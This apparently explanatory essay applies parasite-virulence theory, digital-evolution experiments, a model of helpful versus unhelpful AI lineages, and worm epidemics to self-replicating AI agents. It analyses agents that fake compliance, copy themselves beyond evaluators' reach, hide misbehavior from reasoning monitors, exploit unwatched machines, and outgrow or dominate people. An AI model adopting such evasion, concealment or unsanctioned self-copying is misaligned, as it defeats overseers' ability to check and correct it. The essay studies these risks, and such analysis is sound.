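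Agents that share a machine have a further reason to do harm. Suppose two unrelated agents with harm rates v₁ and v₂ share a host. The first has an R0 of c√v₁/(m + v₁ + v₂), which is highest when v₁ = m + v₂. If the second does 5% harm, the first does best at 10%, after which the second does best at 15%, and so on until the machine's resources are exhausted. Two identical copies that always choose the same rate do best at 2.5% each, for a total of 5%, the same as one agent would do alone.

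In *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence*, Frank derived a stable harm rate that falls as parasites in the same host become more closely related. Cressler and colleagues describe supporting evidence from malaria in rodents, where the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. Agents from several lineages on one machine are therefore a greater threat to its owner than the same number of copies from a single lineage, as long as the copies act for their joint benefit.

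### How the parasite reaches its next host

In *vertical transmission*, a parasite spreads only when its host reproduces, so if it slows the host's reproduction, it also slows its own. An agent would spread this way if it were part of the standard disk image that a company copied onto each new server. It would reach more servers if it helped the company grow, and fewer if it slowed that growth. A parasite that moves between unrelated hosts, which is called *horizontal transmission*, can ruin one host and still succeed in others.

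In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this idea with phages that infect *E. coli* bacteria without killing them. When the phages could pass only from a bacterium to its descendants, selection favored those that let their hosts grow faster, but more harmful phages did better when they could also infect other bacteria. Cressler and colleagues cite this experiment and several later ones as strong support for the theory. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports the same effect in plants, along with increased resistance in the host.

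However, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, found that horizontal transmission did not end a mutualism. Their phage made bacteria grow faster from the start. The researchers moved phage and bacteria to fresh medium 20 times, each time adding uninfected bacteria to some cultures. At the end, infected bacteria from cultures with both kinds of transmission grew fastest. Yet phages from those cultures no longer benefited the original bacteria, so whether they counted as mutualists depended on which bacteria they infected. Where no new hosts arrived, the researchers recovered phage from only 3 of 18 cultures, so relying entirely on a host's descendants may be risky for the parasite.

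How far a parasite can travel also affects how harmful it becomes. In a population where infection spreads mainly between neighbors, a virulent strain uses up the hosts around it and has none left to infect. Cressler and colleagues report experiments with bacteria and phages in which restricted movement led to lower virulence. Dividing a company's network into isolated parts might likewise lead to less harmful agents, in addition to slowing their spread.

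A parasite that can survive outside its host loses less when the host dies, so most models predict that it will be more virulent. Among 16 human respiratory pathogens, the deadlier ones tended to survive longer outside the body, although a comparison of 16 phages found the opposite. Similarly, an AI agent with a backup in cheap storage loses only some time and money when it destroys a machine.

### What happened in rabbits and chickens

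In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control its wild European rabbits. The virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti. The strain released in Australia killed an estimated 99.8% of infected European rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Within two years, slightly milder strains had become dominant, although people were still releasing deadlier ones.

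The milder strains did better because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from their skin. But *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that the rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains. Strains of intermediate severity spread best, as the trade-off model predicts, and a similar pattern followed a separate release of the virus in France.

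Most of the milder Australian strains of myxoma virus still killed 70–95% of infected rabbits, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. Rabbits meanwhile evolved resistance, which probably favored more virulent strains again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that viruses collected there between 2012 and 2015 could all still cause acute death in laboratory rabbits.

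A vaccine that protects against disease but doesn't block infection can help deadlier strains spread. Vaccinated chickens rarely die of Marek's disease, a viral infection, but they can still catch the virus and pass it on. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed them all within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccination kept birds with the deadliest strains alive, which increased the total virus they shed by several orders of magnitude.

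The researchers then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains did not spread from unvaccinated birds, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, all of their companions caught the virus and died. A third strain, which took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds, spread even without vaccination.

If protection prevents four-fifths of the harm to the host without stopping transmission, R0 in the trade-off model becomes c√v/(m + v/5), and the harm rate that maximizes it rises from m to 5m. Protected hosts then suffer as much as they did before protection, and unprotected hosts suffer five times as much. A cloud service that automatically restarted crashed servers but left the agent in place could have the same effect, and owners without that service would suffer most.

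Whether vaccines caused deadly strains of Marek's disease to evolve is less clear. Read and colleagues say their data do not establish this, although the data do show that vaccination can keep such strains in circulation. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points out that the disease became worse in the early 1960s, when farmers began keeping large flocks in crowded conditions but did not yet have a vaccine. Chickens raised for meat also live half as long as they once did, which would itself favor virulence by raising the background removal rate.

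Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, question how widely the result applies, because the original theory relied on a particular trade-off and gave little weight to limits on transmission other than death. Vaccination can also help unvaccinated birds. *Livestock disease resilience* describes an experiment in which birds that caught the virus from vaccinated birds were less likely to become ill, apparently because they received a smaller dose. This benefit may not apply to software, because one complete copy of a program can do everything the original can.

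### Parasites made of software

Computer programs can evolve parasitism without anyone designing it. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves within a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. The system sometimes changed instructions at random, and when the memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Each program could write only in its own part of the memory but could run its neighbors' code.

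Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. Changing a single bit could make it misjudge its own length and produce an offspring of 45 instructions, which lacked the routine for copying. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbor's routine. Other kinds of program followed:

| Program | Instructions | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | On its own |
| First parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbor's copying routine |
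| Resistant host | 79 | On its own; the first parasite died out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Ran a neighbor's routine, despite the host's resistance |
| Parasite of parasites | 80 | On its own, and by making parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| Social program | 61 | Only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Took over when control passed between social programs |

The first parasite left its hosts their own processor time and harmed them only by competing for space, much as an agent on an idle server does no harm until a customer needs the machine. It could not replace its hosts entirely, because when they became scarce, many parasites found no routine to run. Ray found that the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles. In a test with 20 sizes of host program, 16 sizes remained at the end when Ray added the parasite, counting the parasite itself, compared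 with 8 when he left it out.

Tierra shows that parasitism can arise by accident wherever programs can use one another's code. It is weak evidence of how much harm parasites would do to a machine's owner, because its programs could not damage the simulated computer or use up its electricity. Ray also designed Tierra's language to tolerate random changes. Almost any such change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so real software would need another source of useful variation. Ray showed that mutualism was also possible by splitting the ancestor into two programs that could reproduce only together, but he did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved on their own.

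*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) studied how hosts respond to parasites in Avida, a later system of this kind. Host programs obtained resources by performing logical operations, and a parasite could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the same operations. The most complex operation evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

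Hosts escaped infection by switching to new operations, but parasites often kept the ability to perform four or five, including some that their current hosts had abandoned. Parasites could therefore still infect hosts that returned to an old operation. Likewise, an owner might gain little by going back to an old defense if agents could still defeat it. Avida cannot show whether parasites become milder, because the researchers fixed the harm in advance at 80% of the host's processor time for every successful parasite.

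*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaced random mutation with a language model in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash one another within a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote and revised the warriors, and the system kept those that survived longest and eliminated the most opponents. Warriors that the model wrote without any selection beat only 1.7% of human-designed warriors on average. After selection against each of 294 human designs in turn, the evolved warriors together beat or tied 96.3% of those designs, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

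The researchers also ran contests over many rounds, in which each new warrior competed against earlier winners. The warriors became better against human designs they had never faced. Warriors from 96 independent runs came to behave slightly more alike, although their code did not become more similar. Selection can therefore push programs toward similar strategies even when a language model writes the variants. But the warriors had no host to preserve, and their score rewarded destroying opponents, not restraint. The experiment therefore does not show whether language models would produce milder parasites if the parasites could lose their host by overusing it.

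### If agents can plan

The main objection to applying these findings to AI agents is that an agent, unlike a virus, might predict that crashing its host server would also stop the agent from running there. It could then avoid causing the crash without thousands of its predecessors having to fail first. An agent can also make exact copies of itself, which leaves selection no differences to act on, and people or other agents can redesign it quickly. Slow selection among random variants may therefore have little influence on how agents behave.

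This objection is right about the speed and source of change. However, the formula for R0 applies whether an agent's behavior comes from mutation or a plan, because it only counts how many new agents each agent produces. An agent that planned to leave as many copies as possible would work out the same best harm rate and could adopt it at once. Planning would also let it spare the machines that owners watch closely and exploit the rest.

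Foresight can also remove an agent's reason for restraint. If an agent learns that an owner will wipe its server tonight, it gains nothing by preserving the server. The first consequence of the trade-off model therefore applies to agents that plan as well, perhaps more strongly than to viruses, because these agents can find out in advance when they will lose a host.

Many agents would have goals other than making copies. Suppose that 90 agents only replace themselves, while a second group of 10 grows by 10% a week. The second group will outnumber the first after 24 weeks, even if every agent chooses its behavior deliberately and none ever changes. This shift requires only that the agents' goals differ, that copies inherit them and that removal does not cancel the difference in growth.

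Exact copying prevents new differences from arising within a lineage, though separate lineages can still differ. It could make agents less harmful if copies on one machine limited their total use of it, as in the example of two agents that share a host. But the copies would need to coordinate, and identical weights do not guarantee this. Two copies with separate tasks and budgets could compete for a processor just as unrelated agents do.

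Redesign is a harder problem for the theory because it can change the trade-off itself. If agents found a way to copy themselves using little computing, spread would depend less on harm, which would favor less harmful agents. Better concealment would favor more harmful ones by weakening the link between harm and removal. Once someone has measured these links, the model can predict the direction of each change, but not which design will come next.

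## Whether dependence on people favors helpful agents

The idea that agents would treat people well if they could not run without them goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to a New Zealand newspaper. Butler supposed that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals". But people also eat the cattle they depend on, and the same letter, reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, nevertheless calls for "war to the death" against machines. In Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, the people who hope for kindly machines would accept life as domestic animals, and the text calls their attitude a danger.

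Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, suggested that dependence on people might be temporary. They described computer viruses as partly alive but still reliant on people to create them. They expected that people would at first redesign such software to benefit both sides, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Later the software might revise itself and could end up competing with people.

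Dependence on people does not by itself explain why a helpful agent would do better than an equally dependent but unhelpful one. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a model to find out when helpful agents would do better.

### Why shared benefits do not favor the helper

The model follows lineages of AI systems through cycles of training and deployment that each last three months to a year. Its unit is the instance, a fixed amount of computing that can run one copy of a reference model. An instance earns resources, such as revenue. It can spend all of them on more instances, or give up a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work or the upkeep of infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned"; this section calls it "helpful".

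Selling work to customers does not count as helpful in this sense, because both kinds of instance earn revenue. An agent that pays rent can therefore have a mutualistic relationship with a server's owner while spending nothing on the wider service Lo and Zhao have in mind.

Suppose two lineages have 100 instances each. One maintains infrastructure, which lets every AI system grow by 20% per cycle but leaves the helpful lineage 5% smaller after each cycle than it would otherwise be. After one cycle, the helpful lineage has 114 instances and the other has 120. After 50 cycles, the helpful lineage is only 8% as large as the other, although both are larger than they would have been without the maintenance. People and agents all gain, but the relation is not evolutionarily stable, because a lineage that stops helping keeps the benefit without slowing its own growth.

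For helping to spread, people have to treat helpful instances better than unhelpful ones.

### Helping as insurance

Instances of one lineage share weights, data and hardware, so a faulty update, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. In Lo and Zhao's model, such a stoppage happens with probability *p* in each cycle. People then restore each helpful instance with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.

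As an example, let the failure probability be 0.02, the cost of helping 0.05 and the targeting accuracy 0.9, and suppose that no instance can recover without people. In a normal cycle, an unhelpful instance funds 1.5 instances for the next one. Here is how three lineages fare over 100 cycles, two of which bring a failure:

| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Share restored after a failure | Final size compared with the lineage that never helps |
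|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.500 | 10% | 1 |
| 28% | × 1.479 | 32% | 2.6 |
| All | × 1.425 | 90% | 0.5 |

The lineage that never helps produces the most offspring per cycle on average. But growth compounds across cycles, so its two losses of 90% outweigh many small gains. Over the long run, selection favors the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth.

The best share is easy to find if targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself. If a share *f* of its instances help, its average log growth is

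p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

plus a constant. This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. In the example, that is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40.

Lo and Zhao's general formula for the case in which people offer only restoration subtracts two terms from this. Let ρ be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. The favored helpful share is then

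f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)ρ/(2s − 1)

The favored share is zero if the result is below zero and one if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the first term the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance. The second is *leakage*, the protection that people give to unhelpful instances by mistake. The third is *substitution*, the protection that the lineage provides for itself. The difference 2*s* − 1 appears in both deductions because it measures how much more likely people are to restore a helpful instance than an unhelpful one.

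| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (ρ) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favored helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.2775 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.1225 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.775 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A lineage therefore has no evolutionary reason to help if it can restore itself even about a quarter as well as people can. A lineage that depends entirely on people also has no such reason if they target restoration at helpful instances with less than about 78% accuracy. Below that accuracy, people restore more than a fifth of the unhelpful instances, so helping improves an instance's chance of being restored too little to be worthwhile.

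If a lineage cannot restore itself, doubling people's capacity to restore it leaves the share of helpful instances unchanged, because helpful and unhelpful instances increase in the same proportion.

Rewards in ordinary times work better. Suppose people also select instances in ordinary times, with the same accuracy, and give them a bonus equal to a fraction *B* of normal growth. If (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, selection favors helping all the time. In the example, a bonus of 6.25% would be enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. For agents on rented machines, a small regular discount for good conduct could therefore do more to favor helping than a promise of rescue after a rare disaster.

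### How the incentive wears away

A lineage can also protect itself by paying for backups or spare servers. In the example, an instance that helps gives up 0.05 units of growth and gains 0.8 units of expected restoration, a return of 16 to 1, with people's restoration capacity as the unit. If backups or spare servers bring a higher return, selection favors spending nothing on help. Lo and Zhao found that the switch from helping to self-protection is abrupt. Self-sustaining agents might reach this point early because backups are cheap, although a backup is useful only if the agent can find another machine.

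Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect without any improvement in technology. Suppose people have a fixed capacity for restoration, 1,000 instances split it, and each can restore itself a tenth as well as people can. The favored helpful share is then 0.155. At 2,000 instances, each gets half as much human help, and the favored share falls to about 0.03. It reaches zero at about 2,270 instances.

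This loss is permanent if the lineage can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures will keep reducing its numbers, and helping can become worthwhile again. Dilution also depends on the kind of help. Technicians can service only a limited number of machines, but a patch to shared software can repair every copy at once.

### Who bears the cost of choosing

Someone has to find out which agents are helpful. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people take on the burden of checking, while others restore agents at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful agents, the people who check end up worse off than those who don't, and checking dies out. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good. A hosting company could face the same problem if it spent money investigating agents after an outage while its competitors restored every account that paid.

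In the model, selection also favors helping only if enough people check. In the example with no self-restoration, if those who check are right 90% of the time and everyone else is right half the time, about 69% of people would have to check before selection favored any helping. If those who check receive some private benefit, checking can sustain itself once the share of people doing it passes a threshold, but below that threshold it still disappears. The threshold falls as AI becomes more important to people's lives, so the outcome can depend on whether AI spreads before people stop checking.

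Legumes face a similar problem with the bacteria in their root nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they convert it from the air into a form the plant can use, and this uses energy. Since several strains can share one plant, a strain that fixed no nitrogen could live off a host that the others kept healthy. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host Sanctions and the Legume–Rhizobium Mutualism*, tested how soybeans respond. They replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen so the bacteria could not fix nitrogen. The reproductive success of those bacteria fell by about half, possibly because the plant gave them less oxygen.

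The soybean has two advantages over the people in Lo and Zhao's model. It responds to the nitrogen each nodule delivers, which is hard to fake, and it keeps the benefit of choosing well. An owner whose own servers ran better because of a helpful agent would have similar advantages, but an owner asked to reward agents for improving public health would not.

### When penalties reward appearances

People can also restrict the agents they judge to be unhelpful, for example by denying them computing or further deployment. Lo and Zhao treat this as a penalty that cuts an instance's growth by a given fraction. They compare four types of agent when the evaluator makes a mistake 10% of the time. One type ignores people's wishes, and one complies at a cost of 10% of its growth. A third pays 15% to appear compliant, and a fourth pays 20% to copy itself beyond the evaluator's reach. The table gives each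 type's growth as a fraction of what it would be with no costs or penalties:

| Penalty | Ignores people | Complies | Fakes compliance | Escapes | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Ignores people |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Complies |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Fakes compliance |

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties make compliance a worse choice because the evaluator sometimes punishes agents that have done nothing wrong, while agents that fake or escape avoid punishment. If the evaluator's error rate were 5%, compliance would beat the other three strategies even at the harshest penalty. More accurate evaluation therefore makes strong penalties safer to use, at least while faking takes more resources than complying.

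Lo and Zhao cite research in which developers penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Training produced this result, but competition between lineages would also favor agents that pass a test, including those that hide misbehavior.

A penalty also works only while people enforce it. Suppose people lifted restrictions and then restored agents at random. If always helping reduced a lineage's reproduction by 5% per cycle, its size relative to an unhelpful lineage would fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles.

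### Whether some helpfulness is enough

Even if selection favors some helping, the rest of a lineage's activity may do more harm than the helping does good. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, unhelpful activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity must be helpful for the human population to keep growing. Both the example's favored share of 0.28 and the 0.40 that perfect targeting allows would then be too low. A share of 0.28 would be enough only if helpful activity did at least 2.6 times as much good per unit as unhelpful activity did harm.

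When the share is too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, human numbers fall toward zero in the model. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can restore less of it, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. AI's influence then shrinks, which keeps human numbers from falling to zero. Butler's idea holds up best in this case, though the protection comes from the agents' weakness, and human numbers may still fall severely first.

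Between these cases, chance affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which AI could partly restore itself and people's restoration capacity rose with their numbers. In 52% of them, the favored helpful share rose within ten human generations to a level high enough for lasting human growth. In one of the two runs shown in detail, five failures in the first generation slowed the spread of AI, which gave people time to build up their restoration capacity. In the other, only one failure occurred, AI spread faster, and human numbers declined.

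Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, burden of helping, targeting accuracy and required share. With no rewards and no self-restoration, the favored share met the required share in 2.4% of them. A bonus of 20% of normal growth raised this to 36.4%. Even without a bonus, combining more frequent failures, better targeting, a lower burden of helping and a lower required share raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not the odds of human survival. Nobody has a record of lineage-wide failures from which to estimate their rate.

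### How much depends on the assumptions

The insurance argument requires instances of one lineage to choose independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies with the same weights might all choose alike. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favors either always helping or never helping, because the lineage can no longer spread its risk. In the example, selection would favor always helping only if targeting accuracy exceeded about 0.925, so at 0.9 it would favor never helping. Agents with different tasks, instructions and histories may choose more independently, but tests would have to establish how much.

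Selection can also be slow. In the example, a lineage with the best helpful share gains only about 1% per cycle on one that never helps. If it starts a hundredth as common, it needs at least 475 cycles on average to catch up, or nearly 120 years with three-month cycles. People would probably change the rules many times before then. Lo and Zhao found similar delays after people lift controls. In three simulated cases, the median time to approach the long-run share was between 600 and 2,200 cycles. A population of agents that looks helpful soon after people lift controls may therefore become much less helpful later.

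Agents that copy themselves faster would evolve faster, but their incentive to help could be weaker. Suppose the chance of a failure is 2% per year and agents copy themselves every week, so the chance per cycle is about 0.0004. If helping still reduces growth by 5% in every cycle, the hedge falls from 0.40 to less than 0.01. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their limit on the helpful share depends on how long a generation lasts. For self-sustaining agents that spread in days or weeks, rare disasters would give little reason to help, and regular rewards would matter more.

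The assumption that agents inherit their behavior is also disputable, because a developer can retrain a model to remove a habit that selection had favored. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that current AI development resembles domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Yet Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI could gravely endanger societies if it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

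In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines what reproduces. In their *Reply to Boudry*, they add that breeding can also go wrong, because people have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

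Self-sustaining agents could fall on either side of this line. An agent that calls a company's model takes on whatever behavior the company trains into the next version, even if the agent earns the money to cover its own costs. One that runs and modifies its own copy of an open-weight model is closer to the ecosystem scenario and to the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a repeatable way to measure when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

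The model is weakest in how it treats human growth. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful activity harms people, without deriving the harm from what the agents do. But an agent that spends all its income on copies may still benefit its host, like the paying agent on an otherwise idle server. If unhelpful activity did no harm, people would survive in the model however little the agents helped. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people live, since many rich countries have low birth rates. The results about which lineages outgrow others do not depend on this part, so they are more secure than the results about human extinction.

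### Whether people and AI could become one unit

The parasites in the previous section that could spread only through their host's reproduction tended to become less harmful. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers an extreme version of this dependence, in which people and AI rely on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as a single unit. Its main precedent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, is the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes became one organism.

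Selection could favor families whose AI served them well, but only if people and AI did more than work side by side. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that children would have to inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect survival and reproduction. Parents could arrange this by copying the algorithms on their own devices to their children's devices. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) explains that combinations of person and AI would also have to differ from one another and pass on their organization.

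An AI system passed down in this way would spread only if the family did, so evolution would strongly favor systems that help. A self-sustaining agent that buys its own computing has no such tie, because it can copy itself whether or not any particular family or server owner prospers. It could become part of a joint individual only by giving up that freedom. People might lose freedom as well, since many past transitions of this kind involved a loss of autonomy, according to a press release from the German science news service idw about Rainey and Hochberg's paper.

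Müller and colleagues also discuss a major evolutionary transition, but they fear one in which AI replaces or dominates people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that humans keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would rule out agents that decide when to copy themselves, even those that pay all their own costs.

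## What computer worms show about spread and persistence

Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1970s, and researchers have measured how fast several spread and how long they lasted. Some early worms were meant to be harmless. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that ran on idle machines among the more than 100 Alto computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center.

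### A harmless worm that crashed 100 computers

Many of the Altos were idle at night, running only a test of their own memory. A worm consisted of several segments, each on its own machine. To add a segment, the worm queried one machine after another until it found an idle one, which then loaded a copy over the network. The segments kept in contact, and if one stopped responding, the others replaced it.

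Shoch and Hupp took care to protect the machines' users. Their worms contained no code for writing to a disk, and anyone could reclaim a computer by restarting it. The researchers intended the relation to be indifferent by the removal test, since the worms used only computing capacity that nobody else wanted.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded onto it and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that every new segment failed as it started. The worm therefore remained short of segments and kept trying to start them on more machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had built in a network message to stop every segment. Sending it stopped the worm and left 100 machines around the building out of operation.

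A copying fault caused this damage, and the worm took nothing its hosts needed. A broken cable could also make a worm grow. If the break separated the two segments of a worm, each would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the cable worked again. After Shoch and Hupp improved the controls and added a program that could shrink or stop an oversized worm, their worms ran without faults, one for over a month. An indifferent relation was therefore possible on a network where users cooperated and someone could switch the worm off.

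### The epidemic equation

Later worms spread without permission. Code Red infected web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001 by trying internet addresses at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with the logistic equation:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable servers that carry the worm, and t is time in hours. K is the number of servers that one infected server can find and infect per hour at the start. The factor 1 − a is the share still uninfected, and as it shrinks, more attempts reach servers that already have the worm. Growth is almost exponential at first, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, and levels off as a approaches 1.

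Staniford and colleagues found that a K of 1.8 per hour fitted the July outbreak. At that rate, infections double every 23 minutes early on, and the worm spreads from 1% to 99% of vulnerable servers in about five hours.

The equation leaves out owners, who can clean a machine or patch it. Cleaning removes the worm but leaves the flaw that let it in, while patching closes the flaw. Adding both gives

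da/dt = Ka(v − a) − (c + p)a

dv/dt = −pv

where v is the share of the original vulnerable servers that remain unpatched, whether infected or not. Owners clean infected servers at rate c and patch servers at rate p, and this version assumes that patching also removes the worm. At the start v is 1, so R0 is K/(c + p).

Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a server removed it. If owners restarted every infected server once a day on average (c = 0.042 per hour) and patched none, the worm would settle at 1 − c/K, or about 98% of vulnerable servers. A cleaned server would be reinfected after about 34 minutes on average. At that restart rate, owners would have to patch about 98% of the servers for the worm to die out. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that many machines in the real outbreak caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

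Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, but machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and a second outbreak began on August 1. This time its growth rate, K, was only about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the servers in between. But when Moore and colleagues checked samples of the previously infected machines every day, they found that only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. The figure rose to 64% after the worm returned. Some internet providers had also blocked the traffic the worm used, which may have slowed it. A drop in growth rate is therefore an unreliable measure of how many machines are safe.

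### What stops a fast worm

| Worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time | Main limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,104 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes | Few uninfected servers left |
| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds | Network congestion |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 64,500 in the first 20 hours | About 76 minutes | Possibly slow devices or a central bottleneck |

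The 37-minute doubling time for Code Red comes from *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It implies a growth rate, K, of about 1.1 per hour, well below the 1.8 given by Staniford and colleagues, so the worm's speed is known only roughly. Staniford and colleagues also found that the worm had infected most of the available servers before it switched itself off.

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software. It was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. If the worm's spread from a single infected machine had followed the logistic equation throughout, it would have reached 90% of 75,000 hosts in under three minutes.

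Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes per second, and parts of the internet had no capacity for more. New copies had to share connections with old ones, so each added less to the worm's growth. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached almost every vulnerable machine.

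Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but it caused canceled flights and cash machine failures, and it cut off whole sites by filling their connections. Most of the people affected did not own an infected server. A removal test limited to the infected machines would therefore have missed most of the harm, and it could also miss most of the harm from agents that overload a shared network.

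Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues estimate in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it had infected about 11,000 devices after ten minutes. If that number had kept doubling every 76 minutes, it would have passed 64,500 in little more than three hours, but it took about 20 hours. Mirai had not run out of devices to infect, since it later held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that growth may have been slow because the devices had little computing power and bandwidth, because Mirai guessed from a short list of passwords, or because a central system that installed the software could not keep up.

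In late November 2016, a new variant that exploited a flaw in home routers briefly raised the number of infected devices to 600,000. By the end of February 2017, the number had fallen to about 100,000. In the network of Telefónica Colombia, which had held the most infected devices, infections fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the company intervened.

### Why some worms last for years

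How fast a worm spreads is a poor guide to how long it will last. Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Every day, infected machines tried to contact a new list of internet domains for instructions. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those domains, which cut most of the machines off from the worm's creators.

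The machines went on infecting others because each one held everything the worm needed to spread. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used records from the captured domains to follow the worm in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the takeover, then declined by a median of 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

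The Honeynet Project, a security research group, noted that several organizations had reported the Conficker worm returning after they cleaned and restarted their machines. Conficker also switched off Windows updates and security software, so an infected machine was less likely to receive the patch.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in the several countries that had set up national centers to help people clean infected computers than it did elsewhere. One possible reason is that internet providers saw little danger in a worm that nobody controlled and chose not to spend money contacting customers. An infection that causes no visible trouble can therefore persist after it is discovered, at least when someone other than the computer's owner has to pay for removing it.

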